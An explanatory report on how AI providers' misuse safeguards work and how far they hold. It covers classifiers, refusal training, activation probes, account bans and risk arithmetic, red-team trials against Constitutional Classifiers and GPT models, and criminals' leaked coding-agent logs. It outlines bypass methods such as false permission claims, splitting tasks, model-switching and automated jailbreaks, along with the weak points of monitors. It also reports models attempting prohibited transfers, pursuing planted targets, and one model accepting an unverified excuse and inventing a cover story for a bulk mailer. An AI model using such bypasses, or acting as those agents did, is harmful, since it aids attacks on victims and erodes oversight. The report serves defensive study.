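# Whether AI providers' safeguards stop harmful attempts, and what happens when they are bypassed

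## What provider-side safeguards are and what they can stop

A provider-side safeguard is a protection that a company running a large AI model, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude), applies to keep people from using the model for serious harm. The term excludes protections run by the user or the target of an attack, such as a bank's limit on transfers. The heaviest safeguards cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, where the companies judge that their best models could help an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models, rates all three "High" in both fields, one level below "Critical". In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity.

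Blocking is hard in these fields because attackers and defenders use the same skills. A security team that breaks into its own employer's network, with permission, does much of what a criminal does. Anthropic classes such work as high-risk dual use, and notes that only the context of who is doing the work and under what authorisation separates legitimate cases from harmful ones. The text of a request is rarely enough to establish that context. Safeguards therefore let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones (false positives). A provider that wants fewer errors of one kind usually has to accept more of the other, as Anthropic did when it widened the "safety margin" on its model Fable 5.

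### The layers, in the order a request meets them

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement of safeguards for an imaginary developer. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 follow much the same plan.

A provider's first safeguard is to limit who can use a model. It can withhold the model from the public, restrict it to vetted organisations or ask for proof of identity. Identity checks also make it harder for banned users to return. OpenAI's trusted access programmes give verified security researchers and biologists help that other users do not get, though their requests are still monitored.

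The request then reaches an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that blocks requests that look harmful. If the request passes, it goes to the main model, which the developer has trained to decline harmful requests, a method called refusal training. On OpenAI's test prompts about severe biological misuse, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, responded safely 94.3% of the time, without counting the other safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 99.8% for the newer model.

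An output classifier checks the answer, usually together with the request, because a harmless-looking request can produce a dangerous answer. On OpenAI's Sol and the cheaper model Terra, some classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it is still writing. If the activations resemble those that precede harmful content, the system pauses the answer and runs a second check before it resumes or stops. Separately, a fast classifier scans every conversation for biology and cybersecurity content and passes whatever it flags to a slower model, which checks it against OpenAI's policy and blocks high-risk answers.

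The last layers of safeguards operate after the conversation. Automated systems, and sometimes people, review an account for patterns that no single message would show. The provider can then tighten the filters on that account, suspend it or ban it. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that also reports the worst cases to the authorities.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, divides safeguards into three types. Access safeguards keep attackers out of the system, system safeguards prevent people who have access from getting harmful behaviour from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of asking that gets a model to give what its safeguards should have blocked, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range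 of blocked behaviour. Maintenance is necessary because people find new jailbreaks after release, when far more people are looking for them. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them, and retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours.

### A user's attempt and a model's attempt

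A "harmful attempt" can be made by a user or by a model. A user's attempt is an effort to get harmful help from a model. A model's attempt is a harmful action that it starts to carry out while working as an agent, whether or not anyone asked for the action. An agent works through many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to severe harm, with different safeguards for each. OpenAI relies on refusals, classifiers and the later detection of suspicious accounts against malicious users. It guards against unauthorised actions by training the model to stay within the scope of its task, and by using monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can halt it. Identity checks and bans do little against unauthorised actions, which may involve no malicious customer.

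Tests that examine only what a model says can miss its attempts to break rules. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two freely downloadable models a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. One of them, Llama 3.1, never advised breaking the rule in plain conversation. The researchers then gave it a working transfer tool and a task that required some arithmetic first. When the bank software blocked prohibited transfers, the model attempted one in 82% of cases, but an evaluator who counted only the resulting damage would have recorded none. When the software allowed them, it completed a violation in 41% of cases. Llama 3.1 is well behind the models of 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but the distinction between attempted and completed violations applies to any agent.

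### The attempt, the output, the damage and the capability

Someone who reports that a safeguard worked may mean any of four things. The first is that nobody tried to cause harm, or nobody tried again. The second is that somebody tried but got no usable output, or that a monitor stopped an agent's action after it had started. The third is that the attacker got the output but the attack failed and did no damage. The fourth is that the model lacked the capability and could not have helped even without a safeguard.

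| Layer | What it can prevent | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits and identity checks | Attempts by people they shut out | Attempts by approved users, or through stolen accounts |
| Input classifier | The output | Further tries, and the capability |
| Refusal training | The output; for an agent, also the model's own attempt | The capability |
| Output classifier or agent monitor | The output or action | Further tries, and the capability |
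| Account review and bans | Later attempts from the same account | Whatever the user obtained before the ban |

The table includes little about damage because damage depends largely on defences that the provider does not run. Clymer and colleagues give the example of hardened infrastructure, which lowers an attacker's chance of success whether or not AI was involved. A provider can still prevent damage if it bans the user or reports them to the police early enough.

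None of these layers removes the underlying capability. A classifier runs separately from the model and doesn't change it. Refusal training changes when the model declines, but the model keeps its knowledge. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

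OpenAI has measured the difference between what a model can do and what users can get it to do when safeguards are on. It took the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found against GPT-5.6 Sol and ran it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI added further protections. These protections left the model itself about as capable as before. The final result covers only that one attack, and the AI Security Institute's testers found other universal jailbreaks in the same product. To reduce the capability itself, a developer has to act earlier, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

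### From an attempt to harm

One line of probability ties these pieces together:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(not blocked, given an attempt) × P(success, given not blocked)

Here, an "attempt" means the whole effort, which may involve hundreds of requests. Access limits and bans mainly affect the first factor, while classifiers and refusals mainly affect the second. The third depends on the model's capability, the attacker's skill and the target's defences.

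Each kind of test measures one factor. Logs of real accounts help measure the first, how often harm is attempted, but they cover only attempts that somebody noticed. When the model itself makes the attempts, testers can count them directly. OpenAI placed tempting targets around very hard hacking exercises, set its safeguards to observe without intervening, and recorded how often the model went after the targets instead of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and a classifier's recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, both measure the second factor, how often attempts get past the safeguards. Capability evaluations with the safeguards off measure the third, how often unblocked attempts succeed. In the simulated bank, if Llama 3.1 tried as often without the block as with it, the product without the block is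 0.82 × 1 × 0.5, or the 41% that Yu and colleagues observed. With the block on, the second factor is zero, so the product is also zero.

The factors influence one another. Strict safeguards may discourage people from trying. The people who get past a strict filter are probably more skilled than average, which raises the third factor, but the bypass they use may make the model perform worse, which lowers it. Researchers call this loss of performance the jailbreak tax. Because the factors are linked, a provider cannot safely estimate the risk by multiplying figures from different groups of testers.

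The second factor is also easy to misjudge, because one attempt can include many tries, and the share of tries blocked differs from the share of attempts blocked. In a made-up example, suppose a filter stops 99% of tries and the attacker loses nothing by failing. After 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The GPT-6 Astra card reports jailbreak tests that account for repeated tries. For a budget of n attacks, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all n.

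Now suppose each failed try carries a 20% chance of a ban (b = 0.2). A try can succeed, with probability p; fail and lead to a ban, with probability (1 − p)b; or fail without a ban, in which case the user tries again with the same odds. The chance of succeeding before being banned is therefore p / (p + (1 − p)b). With p = 0.01, that is 0.01 / 0.208, or about 4.8%. The filter is no better than before, but the user now gets fewer than five tries on average before succeeding or being banned.

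A user who can open ten new accounts raises their chance of getting through to about 39%, since 1 − (1 − 0.048)^10 ≈ 0.39. Most of a ban's value therefore depends on the identity check at sign-up. Suppose that one user in 10,000 makes an attempt and that 1% of those who get through go on to cause harm. Among ten million users, the expected number of harmful events is 6.3 if users can retry without being banned, 0.5 if bans keep them out, and 3.9 if each can open ten accounts.

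Account bans interfere with testing, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for vulnerabilities. Clymer and colleagues propose splitting the work between two teams. The main red team keeps its accounts, but it learns whenever it would have lost one and takes a time penalty each time. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and that result determines the size of the penalty.

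They measure in time because they see a safeguard mainly as a delay. Their formula for yearly risk is a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of how long people keep trying. Safeguards make p(t) rise more slowly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker needs 100 answers and could get ten a day from an unprotected model. The requests would take ten days. If evading the safeguards adds another twenty, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 30 as on day 10 without safeguards, and anyone who gives up in between never reaches that chance. The AI system's contribution is this risk minus the risk with no AI system available. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity uses a similar comparison, and a jailbreak that gives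 an attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores zero.

The same model gives a rough idea of how fast a provider must react. In a simulation with example parameters, the risk crossed the danger threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that could fix the problem within one month had enough time. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume harms that take a novice weeks of work, and leave faster ones as an open problem.

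### Defence in depth

Because every safeguard lets some harmful attempts through, providers use several together. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual image for it, a row of Swiss cheese slices in which each slice has holes that the others cover.

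How much protection a second safeguard adds depends on how often it misses the same requests as the first. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, a harmful request gets past both 0.25% of the time. If they always miss the same requests, the pair still misses 5%. OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two.

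Test results for the GPT-5.6 monitoring system suggest that two checks can often miss the same harmful cases. On a test set of harmful biology cases, the system caught 87.7% from the prompt, 89.7% from the model's reply and 94.8% overall. If "overall" means that at least one check raised a flag, both checks missed 5.2% of cases, compared with about 1.3% if their errors were independent. In cybersecurity the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%, so adding the prompt check to the reply check gained less than one percentage point. Some overlap is expected because OpenAI chose difficult cases and used one monitoring system for both checks. Safeguards that work on different principles should have fewer misses in common.

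Two classifiers in a row can also amount to only one layer of protection. In OpenAI's monitor, the slower model reads only what the fast classifier has flagged, so a harmful reply escapes if either of them misses it. If each stage missed 5% of the harmful replies it read, the two together would miss nearly 10%. The design does save computing, and it blocks fewer harmless users because both stages must agree before a block.

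Long attacks give the defender one advantage, because each step is another chance to block them. OpenAI estimates that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker had a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each of 50 steps and could not retry, the chance of completing all 50 would be about 0.5%. A universal jailbreak removes that advantage, which is why OpenAI worries about it far more than about a trick that works once. Attackers can also split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products, which OpenAI lists among the threats for Astra. A filter that checks each request separately would find nothing to block, and a review of one account covers only the steps taken there.

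## How long filters hold against expert testers

The best-documented filter is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explained in *Constitutional Classifiers* how the first version worked and invited outsiders to break it. A year later, Anthropic reported on a successor that takes less computing power to run.

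### From written rules to a live block

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into permitted and restricted categories. In the example for chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, but restrict help with acquiring dangerous chemicals, purifying them or making them at scale. The permitted categories are meant to limit false positives, because a classifier trained only on restricted content could easily learn to block chemistry in general.

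Anthropic then used a language model, which it had trained to be helpful but not to refuse, to turn the rules into training examples. This model wrote requests across all the categories, followed by harmful and harmless answers, and a second model removed any accidental refusals. To make the examples more varied, Anthropic translated and paraphrased them and combined them with known jailbreaks. It also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and added ordinary harmless requests from contractors.

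Anthropic fine-tuned two language models on the labelled examples, training one further as an input classifier and the other as an output classifier. After each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. In training, Anthropic compared each estimate with the label for the whole text, so the classifier learned to recognise a harmful answer from its opening.

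In live use, the system stops the answer as soon as an estimate passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 and estimates of 0.02, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.71, the answer would end at the fourth token. A lower threshold stops more attacks but interrupts more harmless answers. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

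### The first trial

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked at least three of those requests. Each tester tried to find a single technique that would get answers to the same ten prohibited questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. An automated grader scored the answers against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's points.

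No tester found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers worked 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine answered more than six at that level. At full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best tester answered six across all their reports combined.

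One reported attempt seemed to succeed at first. An error in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier correctly flagged the answer.

Some conditions of the trial favoured the testers. Anthropic told them how the system was built, and for most of the programme it also told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit once. Other conditions favoured the filter. Testers were paid for answers with half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything better. Active testers also averaged only about 26 hours each, which is a weaker test than one expert working for months.

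The most important condition was the threshold, at which the classifiers in the trial refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product. That refusal rate would make them useless in practice. The trial established that a filter can withstand thousands of hours of attack if it is also allowed to refuse nearly half of all requests.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. It raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On a large set of jailbreak attempts unlike those in its training data, the success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. But software had generated those attempts in advance, and no human testers tried to adapt their attacks to the new classifiers. The work's two main results, no universal jailbreak and a 0.38-point rise in refusals,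 therefore come from different systems.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed by replaying a tenth of the testers' requests against different set-ups. The requests succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is low because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filter, so even an unguarded model gave them little of use.

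To connect such results to real harm, Sharma and colleagues treat a weapons project as a series of independent steps. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the attacker has no universal jailbreak, the chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is about 0.6%.

### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by attacking a first-generation system with a realistic threshold, set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection. This time the testers found universal jailbreaks. In 695,000 requests they found 13 "high-risk" flaws, techniques that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each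 of these four. The threshold is the most obvious cause of the difference from the first trial, but it may not explain all of it, because the classifiers and the guarded model had also changed.

The old design used separate classifiers to check requests and answers, but an answer can look harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads both together. The rate of high-risk flaws per request fell by about half, but the filter needed 50% more compute. They reduced this with a two-stage design like OpenAI's, in which a lightweight classifier selects what the more compute-intensive one reads.

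In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a formula that multiplies the main model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe's computation at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier.

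Training the probe raises a difficulty, because each example has one label for the whole exchange and many harmful exchanges open harmlessly. Suppose that two answers share the same opening and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position t in the text by

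w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ),

where z_t is the probe's score at that position, averaged over 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The harmless opening of a harmful answer barely affects training, while a confident false alarm brings a heavy penalty. That suits a live filter, because a single alarm ends the answer.

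The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The combination worked better than either alone, and better than two separate classifiers together, because the errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent of each other. To limit what the probe misses, Anthropic set it to escalate about 110 exchanges for every one that the system finally refuses.

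Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and sent about 198,000 requests. They found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak. The table shows the amount of computing relative to the first-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues attacked.

| Version | Requests from testers | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks in the trial | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost |
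|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, realistic threshold | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The first-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues attacked themselves had a rate of 0.073%, so the improvement over that system is much smaller.

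The gain in robustness is less certain, because testers found only one flaw in the final version. If that version had been as easy to break as the first-generation system, 198,000 requests would have produced 3.7 flaws on average, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. If it had been as easy to break as the exchange classifier, that chance would have been about 48%. Both percentages hold only if flaws turn up independently and at a constant rate. The trial gives some evidence that the final version is harder to break than the first generation, and almost none that it is harder to break than the exchange classifier.

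Whether a reward programme finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who takes part. Participants found none in the version with two stages and no probe, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and also defeated the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5. This suggests that attackers can replace some expert time with computing.

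### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of many companies, so its results show whether Anthropic's experience is typical. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. The jailbroken models gave prohibited information with an accuracy close to that of a similar model with no safeguards.

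However, bypassing the safeguards had come to take much more effort. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed about ten minutes to bypass the earlier system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

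The comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it is a poor guide to the whole industry. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Within a single model, bypasses were often much easier to find for other kinds of harmful request than for biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

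Part of the reason is that companies build some classifiers to cover only one subject, as Anthropic did for weapons. A filter would also disrupt more legitimate use in some subjects than in others. A provider can refuse most detailed questions about dangerous pathogens and inconvenience relatively few people, but far more people have lawful reasons to ask how to attack a computer system.

In a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's capability only weakly predicted how often attacks on it succeeded. The institute measured capability by score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that it accounted for about 10% of the variation between models (R² = 0.097). A stronger model can even be easier to attack if its monitor is less capable than it is, because the model may be able to interpret a disguised request that the monitor cannot.

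The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying them. In its direct work with the companies, it found that safeguards in biology improved greatly after specific additions, such as Constitutional Classifiers at Anthropic, new refusal training at OpenAI and faster repair of reported jailbreaks. Safeguards improved less in subjects that received less of this work. This is better evidence than the competition data, which alone would not prove the conclusion because a weak correlation with capability leaves many other explanations open.

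A more capable model does make a better filter. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. This fits the institute's explanation, because a company still has to decide to pay for the larger classifier.

### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

Filters have a harder task in cybersecurity. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request the company had supplied. It also worked when the model was acting as an agent over many steps. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work, according to OpenAI. The company then changed its safeguards several times, but the testers could not check the final set-up because the version it gave them had a configuration error.

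Separate groups of outside testers also attacked GPT-5.5, and the final configuration blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak that OpenAI had confirmed from their work. This shows that OpenAI had fixed the known weaknesses, but it gives little evidence about whether the safeguards would block new jailbreaks.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added the classifiers that read the model's activations and tightened the cybersecurity filters on Sol, which block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. OpenAI accepted that this would hinder some legitimate users and let them retry blocked requests on a less capable model. It also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100, an older Nvidia chip, for about 80 years. Four private testing companies attacked the system for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything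 they reported before the launch in July.

The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model do long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing attacks on them, with no apparent loss of skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

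Expert testers took six hours to find a bypass for GPT-5.5 and found one for GPT-5.6 "within hours", so OpenAI's extra work does not appear to have delayed them. However, the GPT-5.6 testers had unusual advantages. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the monitor that judged their requests, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outside attacker usually learns only that an attempt failed. The results therefore show that well-informed experts could find bypasses quickly, but not how long an ordinary attacker would need.

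With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI concentrated on the model's own refusals. With the other safeguards off, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that refusals of jailbreaks seeking help with severe biological misuse rose from 10.3% to 98.2%. The gains are large partly because other AI models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. To check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model not used in Astra's training.

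The cheaper models in the same family were less robust. GPT-6 Sol refused 81.3% of the severe biology jailbreaks, and GPT-6 Luna refused 73.0%. A provider's best result therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well its other products resist jailbreaks.

Four private testing companies also attacked Astra with its full safeguards in place, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, a technique had to unlock behaviour that the policy forbids while leaving the model able to do the task well. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added protections against them. Its staff had the advantage of reading the model's private reasoning and the internal policies. OpenAI's account of the jailbreak testing includes no trial by the strongest known opponent, the AI Security Institute, whose testers had succeeded in every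 round against GPT-5.6.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how Astra handled direct requests. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%, so some of the improvement came from refusing more requests in general.

### The spread between providers

Unlike the institute, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) names the companies whose models it compares. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, a network-equipment company that also sells AI security products. They tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single-message attacks and made a further 6,986 attacks in total in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the replies.

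Attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% with one message and from 7.9% to 88.3% over several. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-message rate, 2.2%, which rose to 11.2% over several messages. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% to 24.7%, and for Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18.1% to 73.4%. Single-message tests may therefore greatly understate how vulnerable a model is to a persistent attacker.

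More messages did not always help the attacker. Attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in the longer conversations, and the success rate for Nova Lite was almost 35 percentage points lower. This suggests that the two tests differed in more than length, and that the gap between their results does not measure the effect of persistence alone. Conley and Chang also found that turning on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate in longer conversations by about 45 points.

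Small differences in the ranking mean little, but a spread of 80 points is far too wide to be noise. The longer attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model if evenly divided. If attacks within one conversation tend to succeed or fail together, a rate near 50% could be off by about ten points in either direction.

Expert red-team trials measure something different from Conley and Chang's tests for Cisco. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions used in finished products, so their figures mainly reflect refusal training. They also included requests for milder material, such as profanity and hate speech, alongside requests for dangerous help. Most importantly, they report the share of attacks that succeed, while the AI Security Institute reports how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on almost any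 harmful request. A model that resists 98% of Cisco's single messages may still have a universal jailbreak, and a good classifier may protect a model that fails most of them.

### Whether a bypass in every system means failure

A simple reading of the institute's finding is that safeguards do not work. An attacker needs only one bypass, and seven hours is less than a working day. A criminal group or a government could easily pay for that much work, or match the $15,000 that Anthropic offered for a universal jailbreak.

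The hours that an expert tester needs to bypass a filter are a fair measure of protection only while jailbreaks stay private or the provider fixes them quickly. If one expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and publishes it, and 100 people use it before the provider reacts, the expert's time averages about four minutes per user. The institute's ten-minute bypass was similar, since the expert only had to find a published weakness and apply it. The usual argument that most people who might misuse a model are not experts and will give up long before seven hours is plausible, but it assumes that each of them has to find a bypass alone.

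Providers now promise to fix bypasses quickly. OpenAI runs a rapid-response team around the clock and keeps searching for new jailbreaks after release. But fixes have so far removed individual techniques and left others to find, as the repeated rounds with GPT-5.6 showed. A provider has to keep finding bypasses faster than attackers can find and share them, and it cannot fix one that an attacker keeps secret.

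An attacker searching for a new bypass also risks detection. Testers of the first-generation classifiers sent an average of about 53,000 requests for every high-risk flaw they found. Many of those requests came from people who never succeeded, so a skilled attacker would need fewer, but even a small fraction of that number could be enough for a provider to notice and ban the account. The time taken by testers who keep their accounts therefore probably understates the difficulty for a real attacker, unless the attacker can easily replace a banned account or test the method somewhere unmonitored.

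The deterrent effect of a filter also depends on whether the people who can find a bypass are the same people who need the model's help. In biology, they are mostly different people. The main concern is a novice who needs detailed, reliable instructions to make a weapon and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A novice is unlikely to spend seven productive hours defeating a classifier, but might use a published jailbreak. In cybersecurity, the skills overlap, because someone who attacks computer systems for a living already knows how to probe a defence, learn from each failure and automate the search. The deterrent is weakest in cybersecurity, which is also where the institute has repeatedly succeeded against OpenAI.

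The UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards are still useful because they can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, even though they cannot prevent all misuse. During this delay, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", defenders can use the new capability themselves, repair weak systems and prepare for attacks.

No single provider controls how long a buffer of this kind lasts. Other developers eventually match the capability, and some publish their models for anyone to download. Users can then remove the refusals cheaply and switch off any separate classifier. For models released up to late 2025, the institute estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. Even a classifier that holds for years would add little more delay than that, unless the developers of downloadable models also find a way to limit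 what their models can do.

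## What criminals' own AI logs show

Expert testers need hours to find a universal jailbreak in the best-defended AI systems. Criminals seldom have to look for one, according to *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study of attackers' own records by Cisco's threat-research group, Talos. Most of the attackers it studied told the model they had permission or split the work into pieces that looked harmless, and the model usually complied. Cisco staff also ran the comparison of 15 closed models.

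### Where the logs came from

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex log the user's requests on the user's computer. Talos collected logs and related files from machines running those two agents, the coding tool Cursor, and Google's Gemini. Attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

Unlike a provider's report, these logs can include users the provider never noticed. They also over-represent careless attackers. That bias barely weakens the finding about simple claims of permission, because a more careful attacker could make the same claims and probably has better methods too.

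Talos presents ten case studies but gives no total for attackers, sessions or refusals, so its statement that most attackers got the models to comply is a judgement from reading the logs, not a measured rate. One case covers 64 sessions and another only two, though the model took more than 4,200 actions with its tools in those two. Two cases reveal little about safeguards. In one, the attacker left configuration files and stolen data but no conversations. In the other, a cryptocurrency-mining operation, the conversations do not connect the AI to the mining software.

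### What a refusal achieved

None of the ten case studies describes a refusal that clearly ended a project, although models refused many individual requests. The table lists six of the cases.

| User | How the model responded | What the user got |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of an attack network | Built the tool, then resisted requests to improve it | A basic attack tool |
| Bulk mailer | Objected, then accepted an unverified claim | A working but faulty mailing platform |
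| Spanish-speaking attacker | Refused | The work done by another model, including a stolen database |
| Brazilian security tester | Refused some requests and carried out others | About 1.9 million password guesses, none successful |
| Operators of Hephaestus, an automated hacking toolkit | Refused little or nothing | Several break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia |
| Chinese-speaking operator | Did most of the technical work | Recordings from private cameras, but no control of the server |

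The operator of the attack network wanted software for distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines. They first said they were testing the defences of their own home network. The model asked about the target and then wrote the software. The operator's later complaints about machines that would not connect suggested that they controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then began to refuse, and kept refusing while the operator insisted that the devices were their own virtual machines.

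By then, the user had a basic tool. The late refusals still had some value, because the user understood little programming and needed the model's help with every repair. Talos thought the user might be able to make money from attacks if they could persuade the model to cooperate again.

In the bulk-mail case, the model at first called a plan to send messages to tens of millions of addresses "phishing-adjacent", because many recipients had never signed up for the service named in the message. When the user replied that the addresses belonged to former users, the model accepted this without evidence, concluded that "the ethical question evaporates", and made up an innocent explanation for the names of the mailing lists.

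The Spanish-speaking attacker met a firmer refusal when trying to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram, some of which handle cryptocurrency. After trying for a long time to persuade the first model, the attacker switched to an "uncensored" model, which lacked the usual refusals. It did the work quickly, and the attacker then let an agent go through a list of applications on its own. In at least one case, the agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal. The attacker also built a copy of one victim's application that connected users' wallets to the attacker's server.

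The first provider could count this as a successful block, since its model gave no help with the attack, but the refusal at most delayed the harm to the victims. An attacker who can choose among models only has to get past the weakest safeguards on any model good enough for the job. Switching hinders the attacker more when the uncensored models are much less capable, but here the uncensored model was capable enough.

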